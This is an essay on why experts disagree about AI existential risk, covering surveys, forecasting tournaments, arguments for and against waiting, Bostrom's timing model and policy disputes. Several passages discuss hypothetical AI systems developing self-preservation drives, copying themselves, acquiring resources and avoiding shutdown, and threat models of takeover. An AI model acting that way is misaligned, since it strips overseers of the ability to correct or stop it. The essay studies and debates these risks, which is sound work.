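For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew certain technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

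Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent thought that people generally overstate those risks, and 42 percent thought that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77 and 42 add up to 119, at least 19 percent must have agreed that researchers should be concerned while also thinking that AGI is too far away to worry about. Perhaps they were thinking of misuse, or of systems well short of AGI.

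Respondents who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" perspective, which is close to the fine-by-default view. His "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspective combines concern about catastrophe with the belief that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

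These clusters are looser than their names suggest. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25. If half the respondents agree with each of two statements, a correlation of 0.25 means that 62.5 percent of those who accept the first also accept the second, compared with 37.5 percent of those who reject the first. Many people must therefore hold a mixture of the two perspectives.

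Many respondents barely knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. (The survey's abstract wrongly says that only 21 percent had heard of it.) A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. Respondents who knew more about AI safety were also more worried. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 percent thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

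Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Much of this correlation could come from the roughly ten safety researchers in the survey, who know the terms and worry far more than the other respondents. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

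Even a strong link between knowledge and worry wouldn't show which side is right. People who can explain how viruses mutate are probably more worried about pandemics, and their knowledge may well cause the worry. People who can explain transubstantiation are more likely to be Catholic, but most of those Catholics learned the doctrine because they were already Catholic. Field's correlation would look the same whether knowledge led to worry or worry led to knowledge. Sceptics can also point out that the most worried respondents knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

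Field then had respondents read a short passage, such as Stuart Russell's summary of the case for worry or a news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the passages changed their answers much. This counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, although a few paragraphs are unlikely to change a professional's mind.

### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave people much longer to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 with eleven "concerned" participants, all specialists, and eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs by video to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant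 spent 31.

Hardly anyone switched sides. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments or the public had begun to take the danger seriously.

Each side could state the other's main arguments well, so they probably didn't disagree because of a misunderstanding. The organisers had also picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is wider than the gap between typical experts. Such stubbornness also occurs in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of scholars who had worked on a joint project with their opponents said beliefs had shifted, while 24 percent said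 they hadn't and most of the others said it was complicated.

Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 AI will think better than people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics apparently expected AI to be capable of nearly all intellectual work centuries before it displaced people in this way, which puts them much closer to the fine-by-default view than to the far-off view.

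Part of the gap comes from a narrow definition. In this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years with either fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. A world in which AI permanently ruled billions of healthy people wouldn't count. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100 was 1 percent among the sceptics and 32 percent among the concerned group, which is still a large difference but a smaller ratio than for existential catastrophe. For a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 30 and 40 percent.

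Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

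Arithmetic explains some of this. A person who thinks a catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance can't consistently expect to become much more worried. If she thought new evidence had a 20 percent chance of raising her estimate to 1 percent, her estimate today should already be at least 0.2 percent.

The groups also differed on what evidence would change their minds. Progress in alignment research would have changed the concerned group's views most, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal new technologies or machines that actually sought power. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. It is hard to think of a discovery before 2030 that would settle which starting point to use.

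*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and concludes that they disagree mostly about causes and predictions. This supports the view that people differ mainly in what they expect rather than in what they value, which is mildly encouraging because evidence can eventually settle a prediction.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament against the answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, so sceptics can't dismiss the specialists as poor forecasters, nor can advocates dismiss the superforecasters as ignorant of the subject. In the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers say that questions resolving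 in 2030 will help to show whether the better medium-term forecasters hold different views about long-term risk.

### How the question changes the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the source of the best-known estimates. About half of the survey's 2,778 respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. Since half the answers were 5 percent or lower, the other half must have averaged at least 27 percent.

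According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent received one of several versions of the question at random, and the medians were all either 5 or 10 percent. The 10 percent came from a version about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, and a disaster from one cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. Naming a cause presumably made the disaster easier to imagine.

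Many of these researchers don't fit neatly into either camp. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. So about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33) expected things to go well but also saw a serious risk of disaster.

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the questions take a "doomer" perspective, partly because some of them require respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will exist. That is a reasonable objection to those questions, since people who think advanced AI is far off are calm mainly because they don't expect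 such machines soon. If many people declined for the same reason, the results also overstate the profession's concern.

Researchers seldom mention extinction when they describe AI's dangers in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* puts concern about existential risk at only 3 percent, although a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Someone could, without contradiction, think AI has a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation and still name misinformation when asked about its dangers, because misinformation is already happening.

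Survey results depend at least as much on who answers as on what they are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event on the subject at Harvard gave an average risk of 50.5 percent before it began. Their question was adapted from the AI Impacts one, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are not typical.

The table gives median estimates for several kinds of disaster. Its last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which describes a survey from May and June 2026.

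| Who answered | When | What AI would have to cause | Median chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Tournament specialists | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned group, after discussion | 2023 | Extinction or a million-year collapse, starting by 2100 | 20% |
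| Sceptics, after discussion | 2023 | The same | 0.12% |
| Expert panel | 2026 | An event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | The same | 70% |

In the last row, the superforecasters were slightly *more* pessimistic than the experts, so people can evidently doubt that AI will kill everyone without thinking it is safe. But an event that kills fifty people is far less severe than extinction, and agreement about accidents on that scale is little evidence of who is right about existential risk.

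Opinion may have shifted since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers can want this for reasons other than fear of extinction, such as concern about jobs.

### Can someone hold both views?

LeCun holds a version of each objection. He says that language models will not reach human level, and that when other designs do, people will be able to control them. Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put p(doom) below 1 percent.

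A person can consistently believe both that advanced AI is far off and that it will turn out fine if it arrives. For example, she might give extremely powerful AI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2050, and a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, which makes her overall estimate of catastrophe 1 percent. If surprisingly capable new models lead her to raise the 20 percent to 80, her overall estimate rises to 4 percent, but she has no direct reason to change the 5 percent. That figure depends on what goals powerful AI would have and what people could do to contain it. Rapid progress affects it only indirectly, by leaving less time to correct mistakes.

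This is why a sceptic who was wrong about GPT-4 can still be right that AI won't cause a catastrophe. In 2015 Pinker was already arguing that advanced AI would turn out fine, and LeCun was doing so in 2019, before language models had proved sceptics wrong. Neither invented that argument to replace "it won't happen", as people might suspect when a sceptic moves from one to the other.

LeCun's two beliefs are partly linked, though. He is confident that AI can be controlled largely because of a design he calls "objective-driven" AI, which would plan by searching for actions that satisfy both its task and built-in guardrails. He has said that language models are not controllable. If companies reach human-level AI by building on language models, he will have been wrong about the route, and his main technical reason for expecting safety won't apply to those systems. He could still appeal to markets,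 laws and defensive AI.

### People who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton used to think that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but by the spring of 2023 he had changed his mind. A Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny had impressed him, but an argument about hardware influenced him more. Thousands of identical digital copies can each learn something different and then share it all by exchanging their weights, whereas people have to talk or write to pass on what they know. Hinton had spent years trying to make computers more like brains, and concluded that digital computers might already have a better way of learning than brains do.

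Yoshua Bengio changed his mind at about the same time, after ChatGPT came out. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could arrive in 5 to 20 years. Both men signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that May, which ranks the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, didn't seem unreasonable to him, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

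Both of them first changed their minds about the date. They had known for years that people worried about superintelligence, but had regarded it as a problem for later generations. Once they no longer thought advanced AI was far off, they had to decide whether they believed it would turn out fine by default, and they found that they didn't believe this.

The opinion of a researcher who has become worried about AI deserves some extra weight, because it is unpleasant to conclude that your life's work may be dangerous. Bengio has written that he resisted the idea for this reason. But LeCun knows the field as well as Bengio and Hinton do, saw the same models and wasn't persuaded. Others have become less worried, such as Jan Leike, who grew more hopeful about alignment during 2025. Hinton's opinion is also only as good as his reasons, and he has been overconfident before, when he predicted in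 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years.

### Interests and temperaments

Each side has an explanation for why the other believes what it does. Many sceptics say the warnings are industry hype. On 22 November 2026 LeCun wrote that Dario Amodei had always hyped the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal", and called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism". Open models are those whose weights anyone can download. NDTV contrasts this with a July statement in which Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated banning them. Strict rules for the most powerful models might still help Anthropic, whether or not that is why Amodei favours them.

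LeCun also has a financial interest in the debate. His new company will do well only if language models are the wrong approach, and he spent years at Meta, which gave its models away. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he has money at stake should discount LeCun's reassurance for the same reason.

Suppose the head of an AI company would be 80 percent likely to warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger were real, because warnings are good for business either way. His warning then gives us no information, and we should ignore it. But we shouldn't become less worried than we were before he spoke, because his motive for warning us isn't evidence that there is no danger.

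The commercial explanation also fits some people badly. Good and Bostrom wrote about the danger before there was an AI industry to promote, Bengio is an academic, and Hinton left Google before speaking out. According to the Los Angeles Times, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he complained that the leading companies were *downplaying* how powerful their systems would be.

*Nature*'s 2023 editorial went further and likened talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from real harms. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the journal for casting doubt on the motives of leading scientists such as Russell without comparable expertise of its own. It argues that the stakes are so high that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves a hearing. Talk of extinction also doesn't seem to distract the public. In three experiments with 10,800 people, Hoes and Gilardi (2025),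 in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed some participants headlines about AI catastrophe and found that this didn't divert their concern from present harms.

Other critics accept that advocates are sincere, but suspect that their belief resembles a religion. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending a conference on AGI to sitting through a church service for someone else's faith, though he says the community is "not full of cynics and frauds". Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* describes a habit of predicting that technology will destroy civilisation. It traces the habit to the aftermath of the First World War, and lists bombing, overpopulation, pollution and global warming among the supposed causes.

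If people predict the end of civilisation whatever is invented, as this history suggests, then the fact that many people fear it now is weak evidence that they are right. But the record of survival is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody could have written this history if one of the predictions had come true. Some of the fears also led people to act, as when the great powers limited their navies by treaty in the 1920s. The essay grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which we should evaluate separately.

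Advocates can explain away sceptics' views in the same way, by saying that sceptics assume the future will resemble the past, or that researchers don't like to think ill of their own work. All these explanations probably have some truth in them, but since both sides can offer them, they give little reason to favour either side.

Motives are more useful for deciding which claims to check. When Anthropic's staff say that AI has made them twelve times as productive, or LeCun says that the systems his company is building will be controllable, it makes sense to wait for independent measurements. But anyone can examine the steps of Russell's argument about the robot that fetches coffee without knowing who pays him.

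## Does either kind of doubt justify waiting, or going faster?

Someone can think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still want to guard against it, just as most people who insure their homes don't expect a fire. A doubter needs a further argument to conclude that we can leave the problem until later, or that AI companies should speed up.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known argument for waiting comes from Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google, and by 2015 was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he doesn't try to stop AI turning evil for the same reason he doesn't try to prevent overpopulation on Mars. People may one day live there in crowded, polluted cities, and the problem will then be urgent, but he argued that nobody can usefully work on it now. He repeated the comparison in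 2016, when *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported his view that job losses were the real concern.

Ng claimed that dangerous AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and that he didn't know how to work on it productively. His argument depends more on the second claim, because even a distant problem might be worth working on now if we knew how. For example, if a single sentence in the first Mars colony's charter would prevent slums there, someone might as well write it today.

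There is a reasonable case that early safety work is wasted. Researchers can't test a remedy on a machine that doesn't exist yet, and they may guess wrong about what it will be like. For example, much of the theory from around 2015 concerned ideal agents with a precisely stated goal, but developers went on to build language models, which have no such goal written into them.

Other early work turned out to be very useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people, about 900 times, which of two short clips looked better. Five years later OpenAI used a later version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train ChatGPT. A sceptic can fairly add that the method also made language models much easier to sell, which sped up the industry.

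Ng's second claim is hard to defend now, whatever its merits in 2015. Researchers can make a real model misbehave, look for the cause and test a fix, so there is something to study even if AGI is fifty years away. Someone who expects it to take that long can still doubt that today's fixes will work on it.

### An asteroid and a message from aliens

Stuart Russell answers Ng in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He says that when to start worrying depends on how long it will take to prepare as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start preparing. TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells another of his illustrations, in which aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic out-of-office reply.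 Both stories appear in his book, and a review of it, Overcoming Bias' *Russell’s Human Compatible*, reports that Russell thinks the task is so large that he would start even if the danger were eighty years away.

In both stories, people know that the danger is coming and roughly when, but we know neither about AI. Uncertainty about the date still isn't a reason to wait. Suppose that preparation takes twenty years, and that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between ten and fifty years from now. Even though the middle of that range is thirty years away, starting today leaves a 25 percent chance that AI arrives before we are ready. Waiting ten years to start raises that chance to 50 percent.

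This calculation assumes that the next ten years of work would be useful. If that work would be wasted, starting early gains nothing. Russell's stories therefore show that a distant problem can matter now, but they don't resolve the objection that we don't know what to do about it.

### Waiting for a sign

A more cautious doubter might propose waiting until there are clear signs that advanced AI is close. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that no sign will ever be clear enough. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone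 hears it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving, whereas progress in AI is more like the smoke, because people can always argue about what it means.

He adds that even experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw the first one three years later.

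Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One chose Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". He expected scores to stay below 80 percent. He seems to have been right, but only just, since a system reached about 90 percent later in 2019, after the two years were up.

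A reader's comment on the essay explains why a breakthrough might come without warning. If you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a 1, you should expect to need twenty rolls. After fifty failures you should still expect to need twenty more, even if the next roll will be a 1. If discoveries in AI arrive like this, the best estimate of the time remaining will not shrink as a breakthrough approaches.

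Test scores give some idea of how fast AI is improving, so it isn't quite like the die. People have also reacted to the smoke more than Yudkowsky's essay might suggest. Hundreds of experts signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and in 2026 two leading companies paused some of their work. But he was right that no event would produce agreement, since experts still dispute what the break-in at Hugging Face meant.

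The lack of an alarm is also no evidence that advanced AI is near. The same essay would have been equally correct about alarms in 1965. It is most useful as a challenge to people who say "later", who ought to be able to name the sign they are waiting for and what they would do when they saw it. One commenter expected AI to take longer than Yudkowsky did, but accepted that some existing research was probably already relevant to safety.

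### When sceptics and believers wanted the same thing

In May 2015 Scott Alexander noticed that sceptics and believers in AI risk were recommending much the same policy. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his former blog, Slate Star Codex, describes both sides as saying that a few bright people should start on the problem, but that nobody should panic or ban AI research.

Alexander had good examples. LeCun said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far in the future, people still needed to think about it and design precautions, as bioethics panels had done before genetic engineering was common. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft thought that expecting a virtual receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a jumbo jet, but he also thought the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small. Nick Bostrom expected human-level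 AI later than the average researcher in a survey he had helped to run. Alexander concluded that the two sides disagreed about when to start preparing, and that the right time depended on whether AI would improve too suddenly for people to deal with problems as they came up.

The agreement was never complete. Bayesian Investor's *Why Don’t AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) discusses a survey in which researchers gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, a 5 percent chance, but disagreed about whether this made the problem important to work on.

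It was also easy to agree in 2015 because people worried about AI catastrophe were asking for little, perhaps a few dozen salaries. By 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wanted a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. How much doubt matters depends on how much a precaution demands, so LeCun could support the first request and reject the second without changing his mind about the size of the risk.

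### What half a percent is worth

A person could be 90 percent sure that AI capable of a catastrophe is more than thirty years away, and 95 percent sure that it would turn out fine if it came sooner. She would still give a catastrophe within thirty years a probability of 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent. If it would kill all 8.3 billion people, that is about 40 million expected deaths, or 1.4 million a year over the thirty years. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, and few people think road safety is a waste of effort.

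Suppose that a $10 billion research programme would remove one hundredth of this risk. It would save 400,000 lives in expectation, at a cost of $25,000 per life. American regulators routinely accept rules that cost more than $10 million per life saved, so the programme could be four hundred times less effective and still meet their standard.

The obvious objection is that nobody has measured the 10 percent or the 5 percent, and later events will provide little evidence of whether they were right. If no dangerous AI has arrived thirty years from now, that will fit a forecast of 10 percent almost as well as one of one in a million.

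This is a good reason not to take the figure of 40 million literally, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its being exact. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project ended with a median estimate of 0.12 percent by 2100, which still implies about 10 million expected deaths if a catastrophe would kill everyone. The problem is negligible only if a doubter can be sure of her view to something like one part in ten million. Forecasters failed to foresee the Mathematical Olympiad results of 2025, which shows that their record on AI doesn't justify that much confidence.

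Others object that tiny probabilities of enormous disasters shouldn't determine our decisions. Yudkowsky himself invented the standard example, *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a vast number of people by magic if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number so large that the expected deaths outweigh your money. This reasoning implies that you should pay, so something must be wrong with it.

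A commenter on Alexander's 2015 post compared AI risk to the mugging, and another replied that the probability isn't tiny. The reply is correct for our doubter, whose half a percent is 1 in 200, roughly the chance of getting heads seven or eight times in a row. People take precautions against much less likely events. The comparison has more force against arguments that multiply a one-in-a-billion chance by trillions of people who might live in the future, but the figure of 40 million counts only people alive now.

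A critic can also accept all this arithmetic but deny that the proposed work would reduce the risk. If a programme doesn't reduce the risk, its expected benefit is zero, however large the danger. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, warns that safety techniques might sometimes increase the danger, because selfish developers will accept greater risks than humanity should. Suppose a company will release a system once its chance of causing a catastrophe is below 10 percent. If the chance is 15 percent, the company holds the system back. If a new safety technique lowers it to 9 percent, the company releases the system, and everyone faces a 9 percent risk that they would otherwise have avoided for the time being.

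I find this objection much harder to answer than the other two, because there is no general reply to it. Supporters have to show how each measure would help. The example of the doubter shows that looking for such measures is worth a lot of money, but it doesn't show that any particular one works.

### The cost of delay

People who expect AI to turn out fine often say that caution harms people too. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, made this case in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that AI is code that people write and control, with no wants of its own, and that companies should build it as fast as they can. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, went further and called it "a form of murder" when people die because the AI that would have saved them was held back.

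He is right that people could die because of a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would result in 62 million deaths, or 0.75 percent of the people now alive. If we count only deaths, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Our doubter thinks the whole risk is smaller than that, so she should reject the delay, while someone who puts the risk at 10 percent might accept it.

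No drug works that quickly. If AI's first year would prevent a tenth of those deaths, the delay would need to cut the risk by only 0.075 percentage points. People who think that advanced AI is far off can't use this argument. If AI won't be able to cure ageing for fifty years, slowing it down this year isn't causing millions of deaths. Their view might support putting off safety research, but it gives them no reason to speed up AI development.

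Bostrom, whose book did so much to spread concern about superintelligence, has written a far more careful version that doesn't assume AI will be safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of death is so low that, if it never rose, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, we can expect to live longer by launching whenever

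(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarises the paper as saying that superintelligence is worth pursuing even at a non-zero risk of killing the species. That is putting it mildly.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to our lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

"Now or never" is also an unrealistic choice, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long it is worth waiting while research makes AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1 in 40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, and r the rate at which research shrinks that risk. The best time to wait is then

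t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all, if this comes out negative.

If the risk today is 20 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait under the formula is eight months. If the risk today is 50 percent, the best wait is about nine years. In both cases the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. At that point another year of research would remove slightly less than two percentage points of risk, but 2.5 percent of people would die during the year, and a successful launch would probably have saved most of them.

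Bostrom gives less weight to years added to an already long life, because most people wouldn't accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. This favours somewhat longer waits. He argues that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young. He also expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build AGI quickly and then pause, often for months or a few years, before releasing it widely.

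That last point partly supports Ng, since it implies that the most productive safety work can't start yet. But it helps only if developers pause when the time comes, even with competitors close behind, and someone would have to arrange that pause in advance.

### Whose lives count?

Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting only the interests of people already alive. He says so in his subtitle, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that finding the best timing overall would require considering other important factors. In 2003 he had instead counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

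A small change to the calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that we care only whether humanity survives, and that other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending it each year until superintelligence arrives and removes them. As in Binder's model, we should wait for as long as research improves the odds of a safe launch faster than the other dangers reduce our odds of surviving until then. If we keep the same assumptions about AI, with a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to 29 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1 percent.

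Few people hold either view purely. Most of us care about our own lives and our parents' lives, and would also think it terrible if there were never any more people. For someone who cares about both, the right wait presumably lies somewhere between the two answers. That range is very wide, but it seems hard to justify accepting a one-in-five chance of extinction to save about eight months.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Still, "swift to harbor" is advice to go fast, and a company that wanted to do so could quote it and ignore the pause.

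Bostrom is more convincing when he lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. Exemptions for national security could move the work into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may leap forward when it ends. A worldwide ban might become permanent, or need an oppressive system to enforce it. These dangers don't make every pause a mistake. A leading company that uses its lead to do extra testing avoids most of them, because its pause lasts only until a rival catches up.

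### Did the warnings backfire?

In his essay on the "own goal" of those who say AGI is near, Gary Marcus argues that the people who warned most loudly wanted to slow AI down but made things worse by giving its makers free publicity. He says that by telling everyone language models were about to change the world, they helped make AI companies rich and persuaded the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He connects this with a quarrel in which Amodei resisted letting the American military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones that act without human approval. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was furious, and OpenAI signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes.

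Better evidence for part of his claim comes from Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Worry about AI safety also led Amodei and others to found Anthropic. So people who feared advanced AI helped to start or fund at least three of the leading laboratories.

There might well be a race to build AI even without the warnings about extinction. Google's researchers invented the transformer for translation, and ChatGPT's popularity would have attracted investors and militaries anyway. Marcus's complaint is also mostly about claims that AGI is imminent. Someone can warn that a technology is dangerous while saying that nobody knows when it will arrive, which does much less to promote it.

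If Marcus is right, advocates should be more careful about what they say in public and to whom. That wouldn't mean the danger is small or that research on it should stop, and he claims neither. He says that society should work much harder on AI safety, and that even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot".

### What the doubters want governments to do

People's doubts about AI reveal little about which policies they support. Marcus, Ng and LeCun all thought that human-level AI would need new ideas, but they disagreed about SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. It would have made developers write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and be able to shut those models down. Marcus supported the bill, while Ng and LeCun argued that governments should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Governor Newsom vetoed it.

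They disagreed because they had different opinions about companies and governments. Marcus distrusts the companies and thinks unreliability itself makes AI dangerous, especially in weapons. LeCun worries that strict rules would wipe out open models and leave a few firms in control. Andreessen expects rules to protect big companies from competition and to help China. Steven Pinker finds stories of AI doom confused but counts on oversight to deal with careless developers. People who fear catastrophe are just as divided. Yudkowsky wants a ban, while Bostrom fears that a ban would never end.

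People with very different expectations about AI accept some of the same measures. In late 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, published a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and others behind the *AI 2027* scenario. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't yet control critical systems, and that governments should be able to find out what is happening inside AI companies. They also agreed that transparency, outside audits and accident reports are valuable.

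These measures are popular partly because they are useful even if there is no catastrophe to prevent. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, which helps whether the customer is a terrorist, with or without a chatbot's help, or an AI system. Fixing old hospital software protects patients from criminals now as well as from future AI. People who want to wait for better evidence have a particular reason to support accident reports and audits, because without them the evidence may stay inside AI companies.

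There is less agreement about making these things compulsory. Andreessen and his allies would leave most of them to the companies, as the White House accord of September 2026 does. Marcus disagrees, and told the US Senate in 2023 that AI needs a safety review before wide release, much as new medicines do.
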